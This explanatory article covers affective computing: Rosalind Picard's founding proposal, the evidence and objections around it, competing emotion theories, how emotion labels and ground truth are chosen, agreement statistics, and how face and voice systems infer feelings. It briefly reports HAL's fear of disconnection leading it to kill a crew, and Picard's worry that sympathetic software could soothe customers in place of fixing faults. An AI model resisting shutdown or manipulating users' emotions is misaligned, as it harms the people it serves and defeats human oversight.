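# Affective computing: how machines model people's emotional and mental states, and the ethics of doing so

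## What is affective computing, and what did Rosalind Picard propose?

Affective computing is the study and building of computer systems that detect, represent, respond to or influence human emotion. "Affect" is the general word for emotions, moods and feelings. The field draws on computer science, psychology and neuroscience. Its products include wristbands that track sweat, software that reads faces through a webcam, and chatbots that infer a user's mood from what they type. Much of the work is emotion recognition, or inferring a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice, body or text.

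Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the MIT Media Lab, named the field. Her 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Her 1997 book of the same title changed the last clause to "deliberately influences emotions". The added word narrows the field considerably, since any program influences emotions to some degree. Picard had already written in the report that all media influence emotions, and that the open questions were how deliberately, how directly and for what purpose.

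### Recognising, expressing, having

Picard separates abilities that occur together in people. A computer might recognise a person's emotion, express emotion through a synthetic face or voice, or "have" (Picard's quotation marks) emotion.

The report sorts machines into four kinds by whether they can perceive affect and whether they can express it. Most computers in 1995 could do neither. A few, like the Macintosh with its smiling disk icon, could express affect but not perceive it. A machine that could perceive affect but not express it could become a better teacher or assistant, and Picard thought it would reassure people who disliked the idea of emotional computers. The fourth kind would do both. She left out machines that act on emotions of their own, which she considered beyond the report's scope.

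Picard distinguishes a person's emotional state from their emotional experience (what they consciously perceive while in that state) and their emotional expression (what they reveal, willingly or not). Other people can observe only the expression. So when she writes of a computer "recognising emotions", she means that it measures outward behaviour that probably goes with some inner state.

Picard wavered about computers "having" emotions. In a footnote to the report, she doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings and said she meant "having" emotions descriptively, as when someone labels a machine "frustrated" because it has received too much conflicting information. She opens the book by proposing that computers should in some cases "have" emotions, and still puts the word in quotation marks.

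### The argument for it

Picard came to study emotion while building systems to search images and video. She could not see how a computer would find what interested a particular viewer. As Picard recalled in *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE* (2010), reading about the brain's role in attention and perception kept leading her back to emotion, which she had equated with irrationality and did not want to be associated with.

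The first comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients had damage to the frontal lobes. They scored average or better on a variety of tests and showed little feeling, but they made disastrous decisions and might keep putting money into a failing investment until it was all gone. One patient, Elliot, who had lost frontal tissue because of a brain tumour, would endlessly compare possible times for an appointment. Damasio hypothesised that healthy people attach good or bad feelings to their options, and that these "somatic markers" shorten the search by steering them away from bad options. Picard thought the artificial intelligence of the time resembled Elliot because it had huge sets of rules but no way to identify which considerations mattered. She concluded that a computer will need emotions, or mechanisms that do the same job, to decide well.

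The second strand comes from Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford, who reran classic experiments on social behaviour with a computer in place of one of the people. People tend to evaluate someone's performance more kindly when speaking to that person than to a third party. Nass and Reeves had a computer give a short lesson and then asked the participant to evaluate it, once on the same computer and once on a different one. Participants gave kinder evaluations on the computer that had taught them, and the findings held even for computer science students, who knew that it had no feelings. Picard reasons from this that people communicate with computers much as they do with each other. Since emotion is an ordinary part of how people communicate, a computer that assists people should at least be able to tell, as a puppy can, whether they are pleased or annoyed.

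These lines of evidence support different conclusions. Damasio's patients are relevant to whether a machine needs something like emotion itself, but not to whether it should read its user's emotions. The Stanford experiments are only partly relevant to the second question, because people can be polite to a computer without wanting it to watch their faces. Picard's own group found evidence of this. In *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* (2000), Picard describes asking nine regular users of a large software package how they would like to give feedback about their feelings. Most wanted a button, or something to hit or squeeze. Nobody chose a camera, and one person chose a microphone.

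Picard's recurring example of how such a machine could be useful is a computer piano teacher. It follows the pupil's timing and phrasing, and reads the pupil's face and perhaps other bodily changes well enough to distinguish interest, pleasure and distress. If the pupil is interested and playing well, it offers harder exercises. If the pupil is frustrated and making many mistakes, it slows down and offers encouragement. If the pupil is distressed but not making mistakes, the cause is harder to identify. The pupil may be moved by a requiem, or a key may be stuck, so the computer may need to ask.

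That last case shows that recognising an emotion correctly is not enough to choose a response, since the same distress calls for opposite responses depending on its cause. Picard also changed her mind about the teacher's goal. In the 1995 report, the teacher tries to maximise pleasure and interest and to minimise distress. In the book, Picard warns that the tutor should not always try to make the pupil happy, or simply make the lesson easier whenever the pupil is upset.

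### What Picard took from Clynes, and what she left open

Picard supported her claim that a machine could measure emotion with the work of Manfred Clynes, an inventor and pianist who had published a book called *Sentics* in 1977. ("Sentic" was his substitute for "emotional", which he thought had negative connotations.) Clynes held that emotion modulates the motor system, so that a feeling gives a characteristic shape to any movement that expresses it. He had people press a finger on a fixed button while expressing a given emotion, and recorded how the pressure changed. He reported distinct, repeatable traces from thousands of people for anger, hate, grief, love, joy, sex, reverence and no emotion. He also reported comparable shapes from the foot, and from the chin of a patient paralyzed below the neck.

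Picard adopted Clynes's general idea that the body carries a signal instruments can detect, along with much of his vocabulary. His list of emotions also had some influence, since her group's later physiological experiments included reverence, which mainstream emotion theorists leave out. She did not need his stronger claims, such as his view that a person cannot express one emotion while feeling another.

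Picard declined to say what emotions are, what causes them, or why people have them. Psychologists didn't agree on the answers, and she argued that engineers could proceed without them. She compared the problem to speech recognition. A program that recognizes every speaker's words is very hard to build, but one that recognizes only its owner's is much easier and already useful. Likewise, a computer could learn how one person's voice, face and pulse vary with their moods, even if researchers didn't know whether fear looks the same in everyone.

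The report sketches how this might work with a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool then standard in speech recognition. In the model, the person is always in one of a few states, say interest, joy or distress. The computer cannot observe these states directly, but it can observe a series of measurements, such as features of the voice. Training on that person's data gives estimates of how likely each state is to follow each other state and how likely each measurement is in a given state. Given new measurements o₁ to o_T, an algorithm picks the sequence of states s₁ to s_T for which the product of all the terms Pr(s_t | s_t−1) × Pr(o_t | s_t) is largest. Moving from interest to joy would typically be more probable than moving from distress to joy, so a faintly cheerful tone is more likely to be classified as joy if the person was interested a moment ago.

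This avoids the disagreement over universal emotions but not the question of what an emotion is, because someone still has to decide which segments of the training data to label as joy.

### From a rejected paper to two companies

By Picard's account, the main source for this history, a journal rejected the report and one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. She still renamed her research group "Affective Computing" in August 1995. She applied for tenure with a new copy of the book and no peer-reviewed journal papers on the subject, and MIT granted it. The field now has its own journal, international conference and professional society, according to MIT Media Lab's biographical page, *Rosalind W. Picard*.

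Much of the group's early work concerned frustration with computers. In one experiment, which Picard summarises, 70 people test-played a dull online game for a chance at a cash prize, and for about half of them the game kept freezing. Each person then had a short, friendly text exchange with the computer. One version asked only about the game, and a second also invited players to describe how they felt. In the third, the program replied with sympathetic phrases and checked that it had understood, though it never called itself "I". Everyone then had to return to the game for at least three minutes. Those who had received sympathy played significantly longer than the other two groups, whether or not their game had frozen, and Picard took this as a sign that their frustration had eased. That may be right, but playing time is only an indirect measure of frustration, and the maker of a bad game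 would also want to increase it.

Autism was the other early theme. One of Picard's students, Kathi Blocher, built a system in which autistic children aged three to seven watched short videos and picked up the stuffed dwarf that stood for the emotion on screen. Several children got better at the task, but more testing was needed to find out whether they also got better with real people.

Picard's research led to two companies. In Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014), she explains how Affectiva, which she co-founded, came to sell software that measures viewers' facial expressions as they watch advertisements. The original aim was to help autistic people in face-to-face conversation, but this required far more recordings of natural expressions than the researchers could afford. Market researchers would pay to have consenting viewers recorded by webcam as they watched videos.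 Her second company, Empatica, makes wristbands that record skin conductance, pulse, movement and temperature, and by 2014 it was planning one to detect epileptic seizures. Picard has therefore had a commercial stake in the field for much of its history, and she has disclosed it.

### Early objections

Some of the first objections were plain dismissals. A well-known MIT computer scientist told Picard after a talk that emotion was irrelevant. In *Affective computing: challenges* (2003), Picard answers six better criticisms, which Eva Hudlicka, another researcher in the field, wrote as devil's advocate.

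Two of the objections concern measurement: much of emotion happens where practical sensors cannot measure it, such as in blood chemistry, and people express emotion so differently that a computer has little hope of recognising what an individual feels. Picard replies that people are not a reliable standard either, since they often cannot name their own feelings. She borrows a comparison from the psychologist Jerome Kagan, in which temperature, wind and humidity vary all the time but only extreme combinations have names, such as "blizzard". She expected machines to recognise similarly extreme emotional states about as well as people do, but not to match labels for the states in between, which often have no name. By then her group had moved away from names like "joy" and towards states such as how a user feels when software is annoying. This narrower aim is sensible, but it gives up much of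 what people would ordinarily expect "recognising emotion" to mean.

Critics also object on privacy grounds that feelings are personal, and that detecting them, let alone manipulating them, is "the ultimate breach of ethics". Picard answers with the example of a boss who shouts at you. Nobody thinks it wrong to notice his anger, or to calm him with new information. People change each other's moods all the time, often kindly. The example works because the boss wants his anger noticed. Picard concedes that the question is less simple when someone detects anger secretly and for bad ends, which is the case the critics had in mind.

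Hudlicka's last criticism is that computers need not copy an evolutionary accident, just as aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Picard replies that research has shown emotion to be useful in human thinking. But she concedes that intelligence may not require emotion, even though every intelligent creature we know of has it. There might be another way to achieve intelligence, as wheels do the work of legs without resembling them. Damasio's patients are then a reason to try emotion-like mechanisms in machines, but no longer evidence that machines must have them.

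### The risks she named

In the 1995 report, Picard recalls a student asking whether the subject was "better left unexplored". She first answered that the worst outcome might be malicious manipulation of emotion, which cinema, marketing and politics already practised. She thought a computer that acts on its own emotions was far more sinister, citing HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which becomes afraid of disconnection and kills most of the crew. She saw a dilemma, because computers were unlikely to become creative or intelligent without emotion but might eliminate their makers if they had too much of it. One safeguard she proposed was symmetry, meaning that a computer that reads people's emotions should show them what it is reading and make any emotional states of its own visible to them.

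The book has a chapter called "Potential Concerns", whose topics include privacy, lie detection, centralised recognition and control, and who is responsible, according to the bookseller TextbookRush's contents list. MIT Technology Review's January 1998 review, *Thinking About Emotional Machines*, suggested that whether anyone should build such technology was a deeper question than whether anyone could.

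By 2000, Picard's own experiment had made manipulation seem less routine to her. She called the result with the sympathetic program "disturbing", because companies were already rushing out products full of faults and might now soothe customers instead of fixing the faults. She expected customers to see through that before long. But she thought sympathy might keep working if the program acted as a friend, who offers support and is not expected to solve anything.

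### Feelings, beliefs and intentions

Picard wrote about inferring feelings, but the systems that followed also infer what people believe and intend. The piano pupil, for example, feels frustrated, wrongly believes that the passage calls for an F natural instead of an F sharp, and intends to give up lessons after today. Her pulse may indicate her frustration, but it can't reveal her mistaken belief, which the teacher has to infer from the wrong notes. The teacher can later check her intention roughly by whether she comes back, but no later event settles what she felt in the same way.

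Picard expected emotions to be easier for computers to recognize than thoughts. She argued that a person's possible thoughts are limitless, while a few categories are enough for emotions, and a problem with fewer possible answers is usually easier. This was true for the cameras and skin sensors she had in mind. With a chatbot, thoughts can be easier to recognize, because people who type often state their beliefs and plans outright but leave their feelings to be guessed.

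The three also overlap. *Affective Appraisal versus Cognitive Evaluation in Social Emotions and Interactions*, a chapter in a 1999 collection, analyses emotions such as shame into beliefs and goals, while maintaining that emotions are also felt. Roughly, to be ashamed, someone has to believe that others think badly of them and mind that they do. A system can therefore infer a feeling from beliefs and goals, but Picard gives an example of how that goes wrong. A computer receives the winning lottery number, which its owner played, and predicts that she will come home elated, but she comes home distraught because she cannot find the ticket.

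## How is a feeling turned into a label that a computer can predict?

Picard's hidden Markov model could learn only from recordings that someone had already marked as interest, joy or distress, and most later systems also need labelled examples. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (Shou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines emotion recognition as learning a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of signals and Y is the set of permitted labels. Training adjusts f to make the average difference between its outputs and the labels in a dataset as small as possible. This procedure works equally well whatever the labels are and whoever chose them, so the developer has to decide beforehand which labels to use and who chooses them.

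### Theories of emotion and their labels

The most popular labels come from the psychologist Paul Ekman. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), Ekman argues that anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise are separate states that evolved because they helped people deal with recurring situations such as danger and loss. He expected each to have its own expression, physiology and typical causes, and to start quickly and end soon. He also saw each as a family of related states. For example, he and his colleague Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with the brows lowered and drawn together, the upper eyelids raised and the lips tightened.

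For an engineer, this makes Y a short list of words from which the computer picks one. *Emotional privacy*, a philosophy thesis (Prégent, 2026), gives another reason for the theory's appeal. Engineers worried that people conceal their feelings, and under Ekman's model, the face would reveal those feelings anyway, though later research on faces has put this in doubt. Ekman was fairly cautious. He called his article "more of a research agenda than a theory" and reported that people in one of two preliterate cultures had not distinguished surprised faces from frightened ones. He also left how an emotion feels off his list of defining characteristics, because researchers knew too little about how it relates to the rest.

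James Russell, another psychologist, placed feelings on two scales instead. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from sleepy to highly activated. For *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), Russell had 36 students sort 28 words into eight categories and arrange the categories around a circle, with opposite feelings facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the order he had predicted, and most of the others came close. With pleasure at 0° and arousal at 90°, "happy" landed at 7.8° and "excited" at 48.6°. An angle θ on a circle of radius 1 translates into a valence of cos θ and an arousal of sin θ. "Excited" becomes roughly (0.66, 0.75), and the computer predicts two numbers instead of picking a word. (Researchers have since looked for similar axes in the internal activity of language models.)

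Numerical scales suit feelings that shade into one another. In Russell's study, students spread most of the emotion words over several neighbouring categories. But "afraid" and "angry" sit close together on his circle because both are unpleasant and agitated, even though a tutor would want to treat a frightened pupil and an angry one differently. Some datasets add a third scale, dominance, for how much in control the person feels. Much of Russell's evidence also concerns how people think about emotion words, and only one of his four methods used people's reports of how they felt at the time.

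Appraisal theories, which Klaus Scherer did much to develop, hold that emotions arise from how a person judges an event, and they separate fear from anger on that basis. As summarised in El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost's *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026), the person judges whether the event is new, pleasant, relevant to their goals and personally significant. In one scheme that Ekman quotes, fear is the expectation of failing to reach a goal, while anger follows when some agent causes the loss of one. Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published a larger scheme in 1988, which sorts emotions by whether the person is reacting to an event, to someone's action or to an object.

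Appraisal labels are answers to questions about what happened. Scherer and colleagues' CoreGRID instrument, which *Dimensions and Clusters of Aesthetic Emotions* uses, has 68 emotion features, 21 of which are appraisals such as "the event was uncontrollable". These labels carry more information than a single word, but to assign them a rater needs to know what happened and what the person wanted, and a cropped picture of a face shows neither.

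Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion is the most awkward for engineers because it denies that an emotion category has a fixed bodily signature. People may shout, cry, smile or freeze in anger, and the body has to support each of these actions differently. In Barrett's view, these all count as anger because people group them under one concept. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), which Barrett co-wrote, tested this by pooling 202 laboratory studies of heart rate, breathing, sweating and similar responses. About 59% of the measures rose during emotion, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses within the same category varied a good deal.

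Defenders of bodily signatures can reply that films and pictures in a laboratory evoke only weak emotions. Siegel and colleagues found that the method of evoking the emotion explained little of the variation. This is evidence against the reply, but it is not conclusive because every method in the analysis was a laboratory method. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a study outside the laboratory in which people were asked how they felt whenever their heart activity changed substantially while they were not moving. Each person had recurring bodily patterns, but the same pattern came with various emotion labels.

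Some evidence suggests that bodily states do vary with emotion. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, healthy older adults watched clips chosen to evoke five emotions. The analysis identified bodily states without taking into account which clip was playing, yet those states were still more common during some clips than others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness could partly explain the result.

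The dispute is unresolved. Van Heijst and colleagues proposed a compromise, in which basic emotion theory explains bodily states and constructed emotion explains the feelings that arise from them. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, a reply in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, rejects the compromise as a misrepresentation. If Barrett is right, no measurement of the body can supply the label on its own. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* concludes that a person's own report should therefore take priority.

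### Who supplies the correct answer

Ground truth is the label that developers treat as correct when they train or test a system. It can come from the person, from observers, or from the situation that was meant to cause the feeling.

The most direct way to learn what people feel is to ask them. But they may fail to notice a feeling, lack a word for it or prefer not to admit it, and someone who has just watched a sad film can guess which answer the experimenter wants. The question also interrupts whatever the person is doing, and if researchers wait until afterwards, they get the person's memory of the feeling instead.

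Most large datasets use labels from observers, because strangers can label recordings in bulk. Observers miss feelings that people don't show, and sometimes see feelings that people didn't have. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compares customers' own labels for their chat messages with those of outside annotators. Some customers reported feeling neutral where annotators saw desire, and others reported annoyance where annotators saw none and labeled the message neutral. A company looking for unhappy customers would most want to find the second group, but software trained on the annotators' labels would learn to overlook them.

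An experimenter can also take the label from the situation. All measurements taken while people watch a frightening film are labeled "fear". This needs no rater, but it assumes that the film frightened every viewer the whole time. In *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling*, single events in a film did not always evoke the emotion that viewers had assigned to the whole clip. Picard's computer made a similar mistake when it inferred elation from a winning lottery number. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* also notes that experimenters pick films and stories that evoke typical cases and keep the categories as distinct as possible. A classifier may then do well on those cases but badly on the mixed feelings of everyday life.

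### Measuring agreement

When two raters choose between categories, the share of items on which they agree is a poor guide, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose one rater calls 60% of clips neutral, 20% happy and 20% sad, while the other uses the same labels for 50%, 25% and 25%. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.40 of the clips. If they agree on 0.70 of the clips, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50, which means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

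Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Two raters who each call 90 of 100 clips neutral and the other 10 angry would agree on 82 by chance. If they agree on 86, kappa is only about 0.22.

For scales such as valence, researchers often use the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

In this formula ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ratings, σ_x and σ_y are their standard deviations, and μ_x and μ_y are their means. Ordinary correlation ignores a constant error, such as rating everyone half a point too positive, but concordance penalises it. With a correlation of 0.8, both standard deviations equal to 1 and a mean difference of 0.5, concordance is 1.6 / 2.25, or about 0.71. Without the difference in means it would be 0.8. Concordance is also lower when a model keeps its predictions near the average, because their standard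 deviation is too small.

Both measures treat the two sets of labels alike. If two raters make the same mistake about the same person, their agreement is perfect.

### Acted and spontaneous speech

Acted recordings are labelled with the emotion the speaker was told to express. Emozionalmente, an Italian dataset, has 6,902 short acted recordings from 431 people, with 986 for each of seven categories. Ordinary conversation would not be so evenly balanced. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues compared the instructions with the judgements of five listeners per recording. Individual listeners named the requested emotion 66.4% of the time. The most common of the five answers matched it 79.1% of the time, with 92% for neutral speech but only 67% for fear. A mismatch could be the speaker's fault or the listener's, and the speakers were not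 asked whether they felt any emotion.

Speakers in spontaneous recordings are not told which emotion to express, so the label must come from somewhere else. El-Tawil and colleagues use MuSE, a set of 273 unscripted English monologues. After finishing, each speaker rated their own valence (how pleasant they felt) and arousal (how activated they felt). Outsiders later rated short segments. The researchers averaged the outsiders' ratings over each monologue and found a concordance with the speakers' own ratings of 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal. The outsiders partly agreed with the speakers about valence but did not agree with them about arousal.

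The same comparison on IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted English conversations, gave 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal. The IEMOCAP speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which made them partly observers too. El-Tawil and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference. Acting may account for some of it, since performers try to make emotions visible.

### What a high score against observers means

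A developer who trains a model on observers' ratings of emotion usually tests it on more observers' ratings, so neither training nor testing measures what the person felt. A high score therefore shows that the model can predict observers' ratings. How well it identifies the person's feelings depends on how accurately the observers judged them.

A model can seem to work tolerably well when tested against observers' ratings but predict speakers' own ratings much less accurately. El-Tawil and colleagues trained an audio model on podcast clips that strangers had rated, then tested it on MuSE against both kinds of rating. For arousal, its concordance was 0.48 with outside observers' ratings and 0.03 with the speakers' own. For valence, a model that used transcripts scored 0.64 against observers and about 0.31 against speakers.

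The gap varied with how personally significant each monologue was to its speaker, as scored by a language model. For the most significant monologues, the model's predictions of valence reached a concordance of 0.8 with the speakers' own ratings, while for the least significant they were close to useless. People plausibly show more when they care about the subject. But the same model scored the significance and predicted the valence, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its significance scores, looking for obvious errors.

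Text has the same problem. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, as did five language models from 2024. Agreement between the writers and the majority vote of either group, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. So a program that reproduced the human majority vote perfectly would have a kappa of at most 0.45 with the writers' own labels on any emotion.

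The language models did better than the human annotators, averaging 0.40 on F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when an annotator misses emotions or adds wrong ones. Human annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28. The authors' labels are an imperfect standard, because Li and colleagues asked them which emotions each post expressed, which is slightly different from what they had felt, and some posts were up to a year old.

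Observers' labels are still the right target for some purposes. Someone rehearsing a speech may want to know how it will sound to an audience, so the software should predict the audience's impression. But a company misrepresents the same prediction if it sells it as knowledge of how a customer or employee feels.

### Keeping the raters' disagreement

When raters disagree, dataset builders have usually taken a majority vote or discarded the item. A growing number of researchers keep the disagreement as data. The simplest method is to record vote shares. Where raters may tick several emotions, the share for emotion k on item i is

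p_ik = (1 / |A_i|) × Σ y_ik(a)

The sum runs over the set A_i of raters who labelled the item, and y_ik(a) is 1 if rater a ticked the emotion and 0 otherwise. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) uses such shares and describes how dropping free-text answers outside a fixed list of emotions can make the remaining labels look more unanimous than the raters were.

Giordano and colleagues compared two kinds of label on the speech dataset Emozionalmente: the emotion most listeners chose and the share of votes each emotion received. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of existing speech models. Probes trained on the listeners' most common answer matched it on 92% of the test recordings where all five listeners agreed, but on only 48% of those where the vote was tied. Part of that drop is an artefact of using a fixed rule to break ties,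 because a probe could be marked wrong for choosing an emotion that just as many listeners had chosen.

Training on the full vote shares hardly changed which emotion the model ranked first, but it brought the predicted probabilities closer to the listeners' votes. Suppose three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise. A model that gives joy a probability of 1 and a model that gives joy 0.6 and surprise 0.4 both rank joy first. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between predicted and actual shares, so lower is better. It is 0.32 for the first model and 0 for the second. An assistant that adapts to a user's mood could use the more accurate probabilities, for instance to ask before acting when the emotion is uncertain.

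Vote shares still lose information. Half the raters might tick both joy and sadness while the rest tick neither, or half might tick only joy and the other half only sadness. Joy and sadness each get a share of one half in both cases, even though some raters found the passage bittersweet in the first case and none did in the second. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, looked for such differences in labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that allows for several raters and missing labels, ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. By the usual standards, agreement this low would make the data unusable.

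Some of the disagreement came from missing labels. One assistant named an emotion for only 184 passages, while the other two did so for 1,593 and 1,369, and leaving a passage blank is not the same as judging it unemotional. Other disagreements were more informative. Certain pairs of emotions recurred as alternative readings of the same passage, and the assistants differed in which emotions they would combine. In a second dataset, raters scored each emotion from 0 to 3, so Öhman and colleagues could also separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about its strength. They call these patterns "signatures" rather than causes because the labels alone cannot show why a rater chose them.

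Keeping several people's judgements costs more than keeping one, but language models, which look cheaper, have so far been a poor substitute. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) cites a comparison by Inoshita and colleagues across several datasets, in which language models reliably identified the most common human label but did not reproduce the spread of human opinion around it.

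## Can a face or a voice show what a person feels?

Once a developer has chosen a set of labels, the system has to pick one based on images or sound. Software now measures a lowered brow or a rise in pitch fairly well. Inferring a feeling from these signs is much harder, and psychologists disagree about how far anyone can do it.

### From a video frame to an emotion

A facial analysis system first finds the face in a video frame. It then locates landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth and points along the eyebrows, and uses them to rotate and scale the face to a standard angle and size. Without this step, a tilted head could look like a raised eyebrow.

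Next the system estimates which action units are present and how strong they are. An action unit is a visible facial muscle movement with a number in the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. Unit 4 lowers the brow, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. The codes describe only movement, so a coder who marks unit 4 records a lowered brow without judging whether the person is angry.

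The system then maps these units to an emotion label. In the usual scheme, anger is units 4, 5, 7 and 23 (brow lowered, upper lids raised, lids tightened, lips tightened), and happiness is units 6 and 12. A program can apply such rules directly or learn weights from labelled examples. With invented weights, valence might be 0.8 × (unit 12) + 0.3 × (unit 6) − 0.6 × (unit 4). A face with intensities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 for these units would score 0.40 + 0.06 − 0.24 = 0.22, or mildly pleasant. Many newer systems train a neural network to go straight from the image to the label, which makes it harder to see what the label is based on.

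Vendors have often treated the link between facial expressions and emotions as settled science. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes Microsoft's description of its Emotion API, which listed anger, contempt, fear and other emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated" by particular facial expressions.

The last step is to smooth the results over time, because single frames are noisy. A common method mixes each new score x_t with the previous smoothed score:

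s_t = a × x_t + (1 − a) × s_t−1

Suppose a program smooths its surprise score by adding 0.2 times the current frame's score to 0.8 times the previous smoothed score. If a person says "oh" and the raw score jumps from 0 to 0.9 for one frame, the smoothed score rises only to 0.18, then falls to about 0.14 in the next frame. Smoothing also flattens a real expression that lasts only a moment, so the developer has to choose between more false alarms and more missed expressions.

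### From a voice clip to an emotion

Older speech systems cut a recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and measured each one. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds open and close. If the sound wave repeats every 5 milliseconds, the pitch is 200 hertz. Energy is the average of the squared amplitude, E = (1/N) × Σ x_n², which roughly corresponds to loudness. Timing covers speaking rate and pauses. The spectrum shows how the energy is spread across low and high frequencies, which changes when a voice becomes tense or breathy. The system summarised these measurements over the whole clip as averages, ranges and slopes, and a classifier learned which combinations went with which emotion label.

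The loudness, speed and pitch of speech are better indicators of arousal than of valence. All three may rise in both delight and fury.

Current systems learn their own features. A large neural network first trains on many hours of unlabelled speech, typically by filling in hidden stretches of sound. It learns to turn each moment of speech into a list of several hundred numbers. The emotion system averages these lists over the clip, and a small classifier maps the average to a label. Because the network has already learned a great deal about speech, the classifier needs relatively few labelled clips. Giordano and colleagues trained probes of this kind on acted Italian speech.

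The learned numbers also carry information about the words. Even a system sold as voice analysis might therefore label a speaker angry because they said "I'm furious", although their tone was level.

### Combining the channels

The simplest way to combine face and voice is to average their separate predictions. Suppose a customer says "great, thanks" with a smile and a flat voice. The face model gives 0.7 for pleasure and 0.3 for annoyance, the voice model gives 0.2 and 0.8, and the average is 0.45 for pleasure and 0.55 for annoyance. If the camera fails, the system can still use the voice prediction. But it cannot learn that a smile and a flat voice together may mean something that neither means alone.

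Another method joins the measurements from all channels into one long list before classifying them, so the classifier can in principle learn such combinations. Shou and colleagues judge that both methods had limited ability to model how the channels interact and tended to overfit, meaning they learned chance patterns in the training data.

Later systems use cross-modal attention. For each moment i in one channel, say the voice, the system decides how much weight to give each moment j in another, say the video:

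α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_j′ exp(q_i · k_j′)

Here q_i is a list of numbers computed from the voice at moment i, k_j is a list computed from the video at moment j, and their product is large when the two moments are relevant to each other. If the products for three video moments are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The system then combines the information from the three video moments in those proportions. This helps because the signals are rarely simultaneous. A smile may come half a second after the remark it belongs to.

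The newest approach hands everything to a large language model. Separate encoders turn the sound and video into lists of numbers, and a connector converts these into the format the model uses for words. The model can then name an emotion and explain its choice. Shou and colleagues write the probability of a label y and an explanation r, given the signals X, as

P(y, r | X) = P(y | X) × P(r | y, X)

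A system that works in this order picks the label first. Its explanation may sound convincing without having played any part in the choice.

Prégent describes an OpenAI event in May 2024 at which a researcher showed ChatGPT his face and asked what he was feeling. It replied, "Happy and cheerful with a big smile and maybe even a touch of excitement." Only the smile was visible, and the rest was inference. The inference was probably right, but anyone could have guessed that a researcher presenting his company's new product on stage was excited.

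### How often do people make the expected face?

An app that labels a scowl as anger relies on the probability that a scowling person is angry. This depends partly on how often angry people scowl (reliability) and partly on how rarely people scowl when they are not angry (specificity). Barrett and colleagues looked for evidence of both for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

To judge how reliably people make the predicted face when they feel an emotion, Barrett and colleagues drew largely on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by the Spanish psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which at that point covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure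 of emotion averaged 0.31. Under the standard Barrett and colleagues adopted, 70% to 90% is strong evidence and 20% to 39% is weak.

Angry people scowl about 25% of the time, according to Barrett in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* puts the figure, including partial scowls, at about 35% for people in urban cultures. By either estimate, angry people usually do something else with their faces, such as cry, smile or widen their eyes.

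Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without having the emotion. This is a serious gap, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time and scowls during a quarter of it. Suppose they also scowl during 5% of the remaining time, because they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Then

P(anger | scowl) = (0.25 × 0.05) / (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

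and about four scowls in five have nothing to do with anger. If they scowl during only 1% of the remaining time, the probability rises to 0.57. Nobody can say which of these invented figures is closer to the truth for a given person, so nobody can say how much a detected scowl is worth.

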